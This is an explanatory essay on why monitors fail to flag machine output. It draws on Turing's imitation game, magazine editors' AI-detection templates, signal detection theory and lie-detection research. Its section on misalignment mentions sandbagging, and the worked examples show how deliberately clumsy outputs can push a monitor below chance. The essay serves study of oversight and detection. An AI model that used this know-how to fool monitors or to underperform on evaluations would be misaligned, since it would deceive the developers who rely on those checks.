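# How Monitors Are Fooled by Outputs That Do Not Look Machine-Made

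## Monitors and their expectations of machine behavior

To detect machine behavior, a reader or a program looks at an output, such as a short story, a reply in a conversation or computer code, and decides whether to treat it as suspect. Magazine editors and teachers do this when they wonder whether an AI system wrote what they are reading. AI developers check the actions of their own systems for deception or sabotage. All of these monitors start from some expectation of what machine behavior looks like, and an output that does not fit it can go undetected, sometimes just because it is clumsy or odd.

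In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed an "imitation game" in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a computer, and has to say which is which. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721.

Turing passes over the error without comment and does not even say whether the witness is the person or the computer. An article in IEEE Spectrum takes the answer to be the computer's and the slip to be deliberate, on the ground that so good a mathematician is unlikely to have left it there by accident. The digits lend this some support. In the hundreds column, 9 and 7 make 16, and the 1 carried from the tens makes 17. The printed answer has a 6 in that place, which is what results from forgetting to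 carry. People make that slip with pencil and paper, and adding machines do not. (Turing could of course have made it too.)

Turing states the argument explicitly later in the paper, so it does not depend on the anecdote. An objector claims that the interrogator could expose the computer by setting arithmetic problems, because its "deadly accuracy" would give it away. Turing replies that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make mistakes chosen to mislead the interrogator. He adds that a malfunction would probably show up as the wrong kind of mistake, so the interrogator must have expectations about the kind of errors as well as their number. Such expectations would also immediately expose a man posing as a machine, because his arithmetic would be slow and inaccurate.

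### Cues, templates and errors

A monitor is a person or program that sorts outputs into suspect and not suspect. Turing's interrogator is one, and a present-day example is Neil Clarke, editor of the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld. *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier on Security, 2026) recounts that the magazine stopped taking new submissions in 2023 because so many were AI-generated. In *Drowning in Slop* (RealClearBooks, 2024), Clarke describes the typical AI-generated story. It opens "In the year 2250-something", with the Earth's environment in collapse and only three scientists able to save it. Each scientist gets a paragraph, then the problem is solved with a major plot step missing, and everyone celebrates.

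Each of these features is a cue, something observable that a monitor may treat as evidence. A monitor's template is the full set of cues and the weight the monitor gives each one. The weights matter as much as the cues. Many human authors open with a date in the future, so that cue alone should count for little, but a story that introduces three heroes at length and never explains how they succeeded is much more suspicious.

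Suppose an editor with such a template receives 200 stories, 40 of them from an AI system, and flags 36. Thirty of the flagged stories came from the system and are hits. The ten machine-written stories that the editor passed are misses. The other six flagged stories had human authors, so they are false alarms, or false positives. The editor has caught 75 percent of the machine-written stories and wrongly flagged just under 4 percent of the human ones. Even at these respectable-sounding rates, one in six of the flagged stories had a human author.

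A count of misses means little without a count of false alarms, because an editor who flagged everything would miss nothing. In a BBC radio discussion in January 1952, Turing replaced the interrogator with a jury and required that its members sometimes face a real man, so that they could not answer "It must be a machine" every time. This precaution does not always work. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited the discussion's script, reports that at the January 2000 round of the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing-test contest that began in 1991, judges took humans for computers ten times and never took a computer for a human. Copeland's explanation is that the judges were determined not to be fooled. If so, the result reflects how readily they flagged (their criterion) more than how well they could tell people from programs (their sensitivity).

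The editor may have missed the ten stories because nothing in them differed from human work, or because they did differ but the editor was giving weight to other features. The second kind of failure is a template mismatch. Counting the misses does not show which explanation is correct, so the same stories have to be shown to a different monitor to see whether it can tell them apart from human work.

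### Kinds of monitor

Human readers like Clarke carry their templates in memory and can only partly describe them. A text detector is a program that scores text for machine authorship. Its developers usually train it on large collections of text labeled as human or machine-written, so its template consists of numerical weights that nobody chose by hand. Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, describes editors who now use such tools despite their imperfections.

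Developers also use language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, as judges. The judge reads an output, or a record of everything an AI system did during a task, along with written instructions on what to look for. Its template comes partly from those instructions and partly from its training, and the two may differ. A probe is a simple classifier whose input is a language model's internal states, the numbers the model computes while it processes a text. A probe can in principle detect something that never shows in the output, but developers still have to train it on labeled examples, and its template depends on which examples they choose.

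### Language models and typicality

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Developers make a base model by training it only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A base model continues text in much the same style, so a careless forum post tends to get a careless continuation with misspellings.

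A post-trained model has been trained further, on example conversations and ratings of its answers among other things, to act as an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Assistants' prose is usually tidy and often recognizable. Most of the machine text that people knowingly read comes from assistants, so they likely expect machine writing to read that way. The output of a base model, which has not had this further training, may well not fit that expectation. Its lapses need not be planned, and Turing expected them from machines that learn, remarking in 1950 that learnt processes do not produce complete certainty of result.

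Typicality is how predictable a text is to a language model. The usual measure is perplexity, which runs the other way: the lower the perplexity, the more typical the text. For a text of N tokens to which the model gave the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

If the model gave each of four tokens a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10, as though it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens at every step. Changing one of those probabilities to one in a thousand raises the perplexity to about 32, an increase that a single misspelling can cause in a short text.

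Typicality measures how predictable a text is to a particular model, so a different model will give a different figure. It does not show who wrote the text. A famous passage that appears many times in the training data is highly typical even though a person wrote it. Typicality is a useful cue to the extent that machine text is more predictable than the human text the monitor has to compare it with.

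### Departures from the template

Degraded output is less competent than a monitor expects from a machine. Examples include the wrong sum and feigned ignorance. In the 1952 broadcast, Turing allowed the machine to wait before answering or to make spelling mistakes. Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, interprets this as also allowing the machine to pose as a foreigner with a limited grasp of the local culture. The program Eugene Goostman later did this by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, though Proudfoot denies that it passed Turing's test. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, says that the winner of the 1991 Loebner contest misled its interrogators partly by imitating human typing errors. It also observes that the test discourages a computer from seeming too clever.

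The same expectation can lead judges to mistake a person for a machine. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the 1991 contest from a referee's perspective. One of the two human participants, Cynthia Clay, discussed Shakespeare, and three of the ten judges thought she was a computer. At least one of them reasoned that no human would know that much about Shakespeare.

Human-like output resembles the work of a particular person or group, and its quality need not suffer. *We Got Hosed* (The Martello Journal, 2026) describes a possible case. In this December 2026 apology, the editors of the small literary magazine said they had come to believe that a piece they had published was AI-generated. They thought they had missed it because it suited their tastes and agreed with their opinions, and they guessed that the AI system had been given earlier issues of the magazine.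 The contributor denies the charge, and the editors, who rely on their own rereading and two commercial detectors, concede that they cannot be entirely certain. If they are right, the text contained cues they had missed, since on rereading they recognized many constructions common in AI writing. They had also assumed that no serious contributor would use AI, so they may hardly have been monitoring for it.

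Atypical output is unusual for both machines and people. Joseph Weintraub's program, which won in 1991, comes close to an example. Every participant had to declare a topic, and Weintraub's was "whimsical conversation". The program repeated the judges' sentences back to them with the pronouns garbled and strung together unrelated remarks. Five of the ten judges classified it as human. *Learning to Play* points to typing errors, while Shieber points to the choice of topic, because a nonsensical reply is no evidence that the speaker is a machine once a judge expects whimsy.

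The contest rules explain some of this. Judges knew that at least two participants were human, and technical trouble had left exactly two. Any judge who followed instructions and mistook a human for a computer therefore had to mistake a computer for a human as well. Robert Epstein, the organizer, replied that this could have forced the error in only two cases. The judges also had to avoid "trickery or guile", which ruled out the obvious ways of exposing a program. Even so, computer experts could readily tell the programs from the people by the same habits that the lay judges had excused. The evidence was available, but half of the judges gave it too little weight. That looks like a template mismatch, although the announced topic means the contest did not isolate the effect of strangeness.

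The categories overlap. Forgetting to carry a digit in arithmetic, for example, is both a lapse in competence and a typically human mistake. In practice, the monitor's test separates them. If a monitor only compares a text with known machine text, it will tend to pass anything strange enough, because such text doesn't resemble the known examples. Comparing the text with known human writing instead may catch the same output, but will also flag the writing of many eccentric people.

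### Authorship and misalignment

In all of these cases the monitor is looking for machine authorship. The objection is to where the output came from, even if the output itself is harmless. Other monitors look for misaligned behavior, meaning conduct by an AI system that goes against what its developers or users intend, such as falsely reporting that a task is finished. These monitors already know that an AI system acted, and have to judge whether the action was acceptable, an ordinary fault or something worse.

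Errors can mislead a monitor about whether an output came from a machine or about how capable the machine is. In the imitation game, a wrong sum suggests that the respondent is a person. In a test of an AI system's abilities, it suggests that the system is weak, which is the wrong conclusion if the system is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The innocent explanation for the error differs between the two cases, so a finding about editors judging stories does not necessarily hold for developers testing their systems.

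Authorship is also easier to verify than misaligned behavior. An experimenter who studies authorship can generate half of the texts and collect the rest from people, and so knows the source of each one. Examples of misaligned behavior seldom come labeled, so researchers often produce them by instructing or training a model to misbehave. A monitor built on those examples learns what deliberately induced misbehavior looks like. Whether misbehavior that nobody induced looks similar is an open question for each monitor.

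### Templates as generalizations

Turing explained where such expectations come from. People see thousands of machines in a lifetime and notice that they are ugly, serve narrow purposes and vary little in their behavior. They conclude, mostly without realizing it, that all machines must be like this. Turing compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English. Such a generalization fits the cases it is based on, but it doesn't help people recognize a new kind of case.

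Clarke's template has the same history. Schneier on Security reports that, as far as the editors could tell, many submitters had simply pasted the magazine's guidelines into an AI system and sent in the result. The three scientists and the missing plot step are therefore marks of submitters who worked this way with the systems of that period. Another system, or a submitter who revised the text, might leave neither mark.

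Experience does little to correct the template, since a monitor learns from the cases it catches and a miss looks just like an innocent output. Clarke acknowledged this in 2023, when by his figures 38 percent of the month's submissions had ended in a ban. SCIFI.radio quoted him as having no doubt that some of the stories he had rejected without a ban had evaded detection, or that he had erred on the side of caution with them. He also warned that some of the patterns he had noticed, such as regional trends, could implicate legitimate authors. In a copy of his post in the AI Incident Database, he declines to publish the patterns so as not to help the people he was trying to catch. Withholding them protects the template, but it also keeps outsiders from checking how many honest writers the template would catch.

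Some editors have gone further and turned their expectations of machine writing into a rule. The journal The New Atlantis now bans all AI-generated text and will presume that a submission that reads like AI is machine-made, according to *The New Atlantis bans all AI-written text* (2026), a news item from the software vendor Entangled Text. The presumption doesn't apply to machine-written submissions that don't read like AI, although the ban covers them too.

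## Signal detection theory and the mismatched template

Signal detection theory is the standard mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions based on imperfect evidence. It grew out of statistical decision theory in the 1950s, and a 1966 book by David Green and John Swets brought it into mainstream psychology. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists applications to hearing, memory, jury verdicts, factory inspection, medical diagnosis and lie detection.

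The theory assumes that a monitor reduces each output to a single number, the strength of the evidence that the output is a target. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, compares this to sensing someone approaching on a foggy street, where footsteps, a trace of perfume and a faint outline combine into one impression. The number varies even among outputs of the same kind, so targets and non-targets each have their own distribution of scores, and the two usually overlap. The monitor sets a threshold and flags everything above it.

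### Sensitivity and criterion

Lowering the threshold produces more hits and also more false alarms. A monitor's sensitivity, d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average score of targets and the average score of non-targets, in standard deviations. If both distributions are bell curves with the same spread, d' follows from the two rates:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0 because half of the curve lies below its middle, and z(0.84) is about 1. The magazine editor imagined earlier caught 75 percent of the machine-written stories and flagged 3.75 percent of the human ones. The z values are 0.67 and −1.78, which makes d' about 2.5. A monitor that guesses flags the same share of both kinds and has a d' of 0. (Medical writers and many developers of detectors use "sensitivity" for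 the hit rate itself, which is a different quantity.)

The criterion measures how much evidence the monitor demands. In the convention of Neil Macmillan and Douglas Creelman, whose handbook many psychologists follow,

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2.

The value of c is zero when the monitor's threshold is where the two bell curves cross, positive when the monitor is reluctant to flag, and negative when it is eager to flag. The editor's c is about 0.55, so this editor tends not to flag doubtful cases.

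Moving the threshold from very strict to very lax and plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each step gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. Guessing produces a diagonal line, and a good monitor's curve bows toward the upper left corner, where it would catch every target without a false alarm. The area under the curve, AUC, equals the chance that a random target outscores a random non-target. Under the same bell-curve assumptions,

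AUC = Φ(d'/√2),

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position back into a proportion. The √2 appears because the comparison involves the random variation of two outputs instead of one. The editor's d' corresponds to an AUC of about 0.96.

Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the assumption of equal spread is often doubtful, and a researcher cannot check it from a single pair of rates. To see the shape of the curve, the researcher has to collect graded ratings, such as "probably human" and "certainly human".

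### The best possible evidence

A monitor can score an output by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that exact output from a target source divided by the probability of seeing it from a non-target source. No other score yields more hits at the same rate of false alarms.

A monitor should flag an output only when the likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold. Landy shows that this threshold depends on how rare targets are and how much worse one kind of error is than the other. If 1 output in 100 is a target and both kinds of error are equally bad, the monitor should flag only outputs that are more than 99 times as probable from a target source as from a non-target source. Airport baggage screeners have reason to use a strict criterion because bombs are very rare, but also a lax one because missing a bomb is disastrous.

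A low hit rate therefore does not prove that a monitor has made a mistake. With a d' of 2.5, equal costs and 1 target in 100, a monitor using the best threshold catches only about 28 percent of the targets, because catching more would produce too many false alarms.

How likely a flag is to be correct also depends on how rare machine-written text is. The editor's flags were right 83 percent of the time, but a fifth of the stories were machine-written. If only 1 in 100 had been, an editor with the same hit and false-alarm rates would have been right only 17 percent of the time. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives a similar example of a detector that catches 95 percent of AI essays and wrongly flags 5 percent of human ones. Its flags are correct 95 percent of the time when half of the essays come from AI, but only about 16 percent of the time when 1 in 100 does.

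### A monitor that adds up features

The theory so far does not explain where the monitor's score comes from, but vision scientists have a simple model of this. *Optimal methods for calculating classification images* (Murray, Bennett and Sekuler, 2002) describes an observer who correlates what is on the screen with an internal template, in effect multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results.

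Let x₁, x₂, … be an AI output's scores on features such as sentence length or number of misspellings, and let w₁, w₂, … be the weights a monitor gives those features. The list of weights, w, is the template. Let δ (delta) be the list of true differences, where δ₁ is how much higher targets score than non-targets, on average, on the first feature. Suppose each feature varies randomly around its average, independently of the others and with the same standard deviation σ.

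Going from non-targets to targets raises the monitor's total by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …, or w · δ for short. The variances of independent features add up, so the variance of the total is σ²(w₁² + w₂² + …). Its standard deviation is σ|w|, where |w| is the length of w as a vector. Dividing the rise in the average by the standard deviation gives

d' = (w · δ) / (σ|w|).

By the definition of the dot product, w · δ = |w| |δ| cos θ, where θ is the angle between the template and the true difference. Therefore

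d' = (|δ|/σ) × cos θ.

The first factor measures the evidence in the outputs and does not depend on the weights. The cosine measures how well the template fits. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the weights are proportional to the true differences. The monitor then uses all the available evidence, and its total rises and falls with the likelihood ratio. *Defining metrics of visual acuity from theoretical models of observers* likewise gives its ideal observer a template equal to the difference between the two images it has to tell apart. If the weights are at right angles to the true differences, the cosine is 0 and the monitor can only guess. At larger angles the cosine is negative, and the monitor ranks targets below non-targets.

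The features of real texts are rarely independent. A writer who spells carefully probably punctuates carefully too, and a monitor that counts these as two separate pieces of evidence will overrate them. The best weights account for this correlation, but the general point about fit still holds.

Vision scientists usually report the loss as efficiency, which *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* defines as the squared ratio of the observer's d' to the ideal d'. If a poor template is the observer's only fault, efficiency is the squared cosine, but people have other faults. In *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise*, people read simulated medical scans much less efficiently than their own measured templates would have allowed, apparently mainly because of internal noise, the random variation in an observer's own judgment.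 A program that gives the same text the same score every time has no internal noise, so a poor template accounts for more of what it misses.

### A worked example

In a simple example, outputs are scored on two features, labeled polish and reliance on stock phrases for illustration, each with a standard deviation of 1. AI outputs score 1.5 higher than human ones on polish and 2.0 higher on stock phrases, so δ = (1.5, 2.0) and the best possible d' is √(1.5² + 2.0²) = 2.5. A monitor that uses only polish has weights (1, 0) and a d' of 1.5. The cosine is 0.6 and the efficiency is 36 percent, so the monitor is still useful but leaves much of the evidence unused.

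Now suppose the AI outputs become a little less polished than human writing but keep their stock phrases, so δ = (−0.5, 2.0). The evidence has hardly shrunk, since the best possible d' is still √(0.5² + 2.0²) = 2.06, but the monitor's own d' is now −0.5.

| | Polished AI outputs | Clumsy AI outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible d' | 2.50 | 2.06 |
| Monitor's d' | 1.50 | −0.50 |
| Monitor's AUC | 0.86 | 0.36 |
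| Hit rate, threshold 1.0 | 69.1% | 6.7% |
| False-alarm rate, threshold 1.0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Correct flags, if 1 output in 100 is a target | 4.2% | 0.4% |

The threshold lies one standard deviation above the human average. False alarms do not change because the human writing has not changed.

Before the monitor reads an output, the chance that it is a target is 1 percent. If the monitor flags a clumsy-era output, the chance falls to 0.4 percent, and if the monitor passes it, the chance rises to 1.1 percent. A flag is therefore mild evidence that the output is not a target, and somebody who trusts the monitor will check the outputs that are less likely to be targets.

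The people running the monitor might well not notice the problem, because the number of flags per 10,000 outputs has fallen only 4 percent, from about 1,640 to about 1,578. Testers could miss it too. If half of their targets are polished and half clumsy, the overall hit rate is 38 percent, well above the false-alarm rate. They would need separate hit rates for the two kinds to see that the monitor does worse than chance on one of them.

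Reading both features helps but does not guarantee detection. A monitor with weights of (1.5, 2.0), a perfect match for the polished outputs, would have a d' of 2.5 on those outputs but only 1.3 on the clumsy ones. A monitor that weighted both features equally would have a d' of 2.47 on the polished outputs and 1.06 on the clumsy ones. For both monitors, the stock phrases keep d' positive on the clumsy outputs.

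### Telling a bad threshold from a bad template

A monitor can miss most targets because its criterion is badly placed, its template does not fit, or the outputs hold no evidence, and each cause needs a different remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors who catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. Usually their criterion has drifted but their sensitivity has not declined, so managers have adopted remedies that would fail if declining sensitivity were the cause.

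A bad criterion alone cannot make d' negative. If the criterion is k standard deviations above the non-target average, z(hit rate) is d' − k and z(false-alarm rate) is −k. Subtracting the second from the first cancels k and leaves d', so d' is the same for every criterion. If d' is positive, the hit rate is higher than the false-alarm rate wherever the criterion is set.

The false-alarm rate can show whether a low hit rate comes from an overly strict threshold. The monitor in the example would also have a hit rate of 6.7 percent on polished outputs if its threshold were far too strict, at 3.0 instead of 1.0, but its false-alarm rate would then be 0.1 percent. A monitor with a hit rate of 6.7 percent and a false-alarm rate of 15.9 percent has a different problem, which changing the threshold will not fix.

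The monitor's threshold is the same for polished and clumsy outputs, but the criterion c rises from 0.25 for the polished ones to 1.25 for the clumsy ones. This is because c is measured from the neutral point, which shifts with the targets. An analyst looking only at c might conclude that the monitor had become more reluctant to flag. Landy instead measures the criterion from the non-target average, which gives 1.0 for both.

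Landy reports that when targets become rarer or errors more serious, observers typically adjust their criteria in the right direction but not far enough. Changing the criterion is easy, though, and the ROC curve shows in advance the false-alarm rate each setting would produce.

A negative d' can also arise by chance in a small sample, or because somebody mixed up the two answers. A larger sample addresses the first problem, and checking the labels addresses the second. If the result persists, the monitor is picking something up. WISE, a statistics teaching site, discusses a listener who detected only 10 percent of the signals in a hearing test, when somebody who heard nothing would have scored about 50 percent. The listener evidently could hear the signals and was more likely to answer "no" after hearing one.

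A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates can mislead when human and AI outputs vary by different amounts. Suppose that AI outputs average half a standard deviation above human ones on some feature but vary only half as much. If the threshold is two standard deviations above the human average, the monitor flags 2.3 percent of the human outputs and 0.1 percent of the AI ones, because the wider spread of human outputs puts more of them above the threshold. Judging by these rates alone, the template would look reversed, even though AI outputs score higher on average. Using the AUC avoids this mistake, because with bell curves the AUC stays above 0.5 as long as targets have the higher average.

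When targets vary more than non-targets, very low and very high scores are both evidence of a target. Landy shows that the best monitor then flags scores below a lower threshold or above an upper one. Such a monitor would flag prose that was either too polished or too clumsy.

### When no evidence remains

Better weights and thresholds cannot help a monitor if targets and non-targets are the same in every respect it could read. The usual measure of how far they differ is the total variation distance, TV. It is the largest difference, across all possible sets of texts, between the chance that an AI system writes a text in the set and the chance that a person does. TV is 0 if the two sources produce every text equally often and 1 if no text could come from both.

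Since the texts that a monitor flags are themselves such a set, its hit rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most TV. On a plot of the ROC curve, this confines the curve to the region below a line parallel to the diagonal and TV above it. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, compute the area of that region and obtain a limit for every possible monitor:

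AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, a detector's area under the ROC curve can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. A plagiarism checker could catch 90 percent of AI essays while wrongly flagging 1 percent of human ones only if the TV were at least 0.89.

The formula gives an upper limit on AUC, and the best monitor often falls short of it. In the worked example, TV is about 0.79 for the polished outputs and 0.70 for the clumsy ones. For the clumsy outputs, the limit is about 0.95 and the best monitor reaches 0.93. The monitor that uses only polish gets 0.36, and almost all of its failure comes from its mismatched template.

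Sadasivan and colleagues argue that as language models improve, TV will shrink and detection will become steadily harder. They concede that nobody can compute TV for real texts, because there are too many possible texts. Their evidence comes from artificial sequences three tokens long, and from texts by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with the whole vocabulary reduced to five groups of tokens. In both cases larger models came closer to the original. But GPT-2 is a base model, and the further training that produces an assistant can move its writing away from the human average, so the trend may not hold for assistants.

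TV also depends on whose writing is compared with the AI system's. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, points out that a university has no single human source, since every student writes differently. If a tenth of students write so much like an AI system that TV is only 0.05 for each of them, a detector that catches 80 percent of AI essays must flag at least 75 percent of these students' own work. Even if it never flags anybody else, it wrongly flags at least 7.5 percent of all honest essays. Garland chose these figures for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones, but the argument is sound and applies to every detector that judges a single essay without information about its author.

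### More text

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that monitors can often examine more than one text. Someone who suspects a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. Each post may be nearly uninformative, but if the posts are independent and TV is not exactly zero, enough of them together will distinguish people from machines.

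Adding up n independent scores multiplies the difference between the averages by n but the standard deviation only by √n, so d' grows as √n. For bell curves, a TV of 0.1 corresponds to a d' of about 0.25 and an AUC of 0.57, barely better than guessing. With 100 independent texts, d' is 2.5 and the AUC is 0.96. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a general version in which the number of texts needed grows in proportion to 1/TV², so halving the TV between human and machine writing quadruples the amount of text required. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) extends the argument to machine text that contains some human-like content. In its formula, making half of the content human-like also quadruples the amount of text required.

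The theorem is compatible with the bound of Sadasivan and colleagues. As Schnell explains, the bound describes what happens as human and machine writing become more alike, and the theorem describes how much extra evidence can help while some difference remains.

Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments are less convincing than their theorem. In one, a simple classifier's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two passages at a time instead of one. If the passages are independent and their scores follow bell curves, the √n rule predicts about 0.81, so much of the gain probably came from something else, such as retraining the classifier on pairs. In another, they estimated the best possible AUC from how often short word sequences occurred in human and machine passages, and the estimate rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for six-word sequences. With only 500 passages of each kind, most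 six-word sequences occur just once, so even two sets of human passages would look very different by this measure.

Independence is the weak point when the theorem meets practice. It requires each passage to be a fresh draw from human writing as a whole, as though a different person had written every post. But all the posts on an account usually come from one person, whose habits show up in every one of them. If these habits give the scores of any two passages a correlation of ρ, then

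d' for n passages = d' for one passage × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

With a correlation of only 0.1, 100 passages raise d' from 0.25 to 0.76 instead of 2.5, and no amount of text can raise it above 0.79. More text gives a better estimate of this author's style but doesn't show whether the style is that of an unusual person or of a machine. Earlier writing by the same person would help, because it would show what is normal for that author.

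Chakraborty and colleagues consider a case where passages are dependent. They assume that passages fall into groups, such as topics, and are related within each group but independent between groups. Detection is then still possible but needs more text. The new evidence comes from the independent groups, and a text with a single author throughout may not contain independent groups. Many monitors cannot get more text anyway, such as a teacher who has only one essay to judge.

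The theorem also concerns the best possible monitor, which uses the likelihood ratio. More text strengthens the evidence a monitor uses, even if the monitor interprets it backwards, so a monitor with a badly mismatched template becomes more reliably wrong as it reads more. For example, sixteen independent passages change a d' of −0.5 to −2.0, and the AUC falls from 0.36 to 0.08.

### What has to be measured

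The worked example assumed the true differences. Signal detection theory cannot supply them for real AI systems, and it gives no reason to expect that clumsy or odd outputs keep some other telltale feature, as the imaginary ones kept their stock phrases. It also does not reveal which weights a monitor uses. In vision research, Murray and colleagues describe a way to estimate an observer's weights by adding random variation to an image and recording how much each pixel sways the observer's answers. In a later paper, *Classification images predict absolute efficiency*, they prove that the efficiency of an observer who adds up features can be calculated from a template measured this way. A researcher could vary the features of texts in a similar way, but people who read stories may not add up features at all.

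A monitor's failure also doesn't prove that no evidence remains. Garland notes that if a classifier has accuracy a on equal numbers of human and AI texts, TV must be at least 2a − 1. An accuracy of 60 percent therefore implies a TV of at least 0.2, but at 50 percent the bound is zero, so the texts may or may not differ. Psychologists face the same ambiguity when people are poor at spotting liars, because those people may be relying on the wrong cues or lies may leave few cues to find.

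## Research on lie detection: wrong cues or weak cues

People in most of the world share an idea of how a liar behaves. Liars avert their gaze, fidget, shift in their seats and stumble over their words, because lying makes them nervous or ashamed. Psychologists know about this stereotype from surveys. Some gave respondents a list of behaviors and asked how each one relates to lying, and others let people name the signs themselves. The Global Deception Research Team surveyed 58 countries, and in 51 of them gaze was the sign people named most often, according to Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*

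Actual liars fit the stereotype poorly. *Cues to Deception* (DePaulo, Lindsay and colleagues, 2003) combined 1,338 estimates of 158 cues and found that many had little or no connection with lying. Liars gave fewer details and less convincing accounts, and were somewhat more tense. But across 32 samples and 1,491 people, eye contact had a correlation of 0.00 with lying, meaning no linear relationship. Liars' stories also had fewer ordinary imperfections and less unusual content than true stories, so a slip or an odd detail is, if anything, a slight sign of honesty.

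### Average accuracy

In a typical experiment, some participants tell the truth or lie on video, and others judge whether they are lying, without special training or equipment. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports of such experiments, with 24,483 judges. The judges were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They recognized 61 percent of the truths and 47 percent of the lies. Their sensitivity (d') averaged 0.24, about a tenth of the imaginary magazine editor's.

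Accuracy varied little from study to study. The best group of judges averaged 73 percent and the worst 31 percent, but large studies clustered near 54 percent. Police officers, judges, psychiatrists and others whose work exposes them to lies did no better than other people who judged the same statements.

Bond and DePaulo attributed many of the errors to the stereotype of the liar as tormented by guilt. People look for signs of torment, they argued, but most liars find their own lies easy to justify and feel little of it. Judges who watched silent video were right 50.5 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for those who also had sound. On silent video, judges believed speakers who had an incentive to be convincing 47 percent of the time and speakers who had none 54 percent of the time. Incentives had no clear effect on how truthful people sounded.

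These results suggest that anxious people look dishonest, but they don't show that this stereotype keeps accuracy low. If a silent face holds almost no evidence of lying, even a judge who looked for the best possible cues would do badly. Five years later, Bond and Maria Hartwig tried to separate the two explanations and favored weak cues over the stereotype.

### The lens model

They used the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s to describe how people judge things they cannot observe directly. For example, a doctor estimates from symptoms whether a patient has cancer.

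The model starts with a hidden fact, such as whether a speaker is lying, which loosely influences various cues. A judge sees the cues and reaches a verdict. A cue's validity is its correlation with the hidden fact, and its use is its correlation with the verdicts. The amount of detail in a statement has a validity of −0.20 and a use of −0.37. Liars give somewhat fewer details, and judges tend to disbelieve people who give few, so using this cue helps judges.

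To handle many cues at once, a researcher fits two regression equations, which find the weights that best predict an outcome. One predicts from the cues whether each speaker is lying. The other predicts, from the same cues, how deceptive the judges find each speaker. Then

r = R_D × R_P × G.

Here r is the judges' accuracy, measured as the correlation between actual lying and their verdicts. R_D is the correlation between actual lying and the first equation's predictions, so it measures how well the cues reveal lies. R_P is the correlation between the verdicts and the second equation's predictions, so it measures how consistently the verdicts follow the cues. G is the correlation between the two equations' predictions, so it measures how well the judges' weighting of the cues matches the best weighting, much as the cosine did for a monitor's template.

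Suppose one panel of judges has R_D = 0.8, R_P = 0.8 and G = 0.3, and another has R_D = 0.3, R_P = 0.8 and G = 0.8. Both have an accuracy of 0.19. Teaching both panels the best cue weights would raise the first panel's accuracy to 0.64 but the second's only to 0.24, because the first panel relies on the wrong cues while the second has hardly any good cues to use.

The short formula assumes that the errors of the two regression equations are unrelated. The full version adds a term for the possibility that they are related:

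r = R_D × R_P × G + C × √(1 − R_D²) × √(1 − R_P²),

where C is the correlation between the errors. If judges respond to a genuine sign of lying that the researcher never measured, C will be positive.

### Four meta-analyses

Hartwig and Bond first looked for the cues that go with being judged a liar. They collected 153 samples, with 4,638 speakers and 18,837 judges, and calculated how strongly each of 66 cues correlated, on average, with the judges' verdicts. Judges were most inclined to disbelieve people who seemed incompetent.

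Next, Hartwig and Bond took the 57 cues for which they also had data on actual lying, and compared how strongly each cue was related to judges' verdicts and to lying. The two measures had a correlation of 0.59 across the cues. The cues were related much more strongly to verdicts than to lying, with an average strength of 0.25 against 0.09, and the difference was statistically significant for 22 cues. After Hartwig and Bond scaled down all the judges' figures by the same factor to remove this general exaggeration, only one cue, arm movements, still differed.

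These are some of the individual correlations:

| Cue | With being judged a liar | With actually lying |
|---|---|---|
| Seems competent | −0.59 | −0.02 |
| Sounds uncertain | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Seems cooperative | −0.41 | −0.32 |
| Gives more detail | −0.37 | −0.20 |
| Seems nervous | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Averts gaze | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Makes eye contact | −0.15 | 0.00 |
| Fidgets | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Competence does seem to be a wrong cue, although its correlation with lying comes from only 90 speakers. Clumsiness makes a speaker look like a liar, whereas in the imitation game it helps a machine pass as a person.

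The two columns of figures came from different sets of studies, which may have differed in other ways. Hartwig and Bond therefore limited their third analysis to the 25 samples in which researchers had measured both the use of cues and their validity. The correlation between use and validity rose to 0.72. It was positive in 22 of the samples and ranged from −0.68 to 0.97. Judges were also more accurate in studies where their use of cues matched the cues' validity more closely, so a poor match seems to reduce accuracy.

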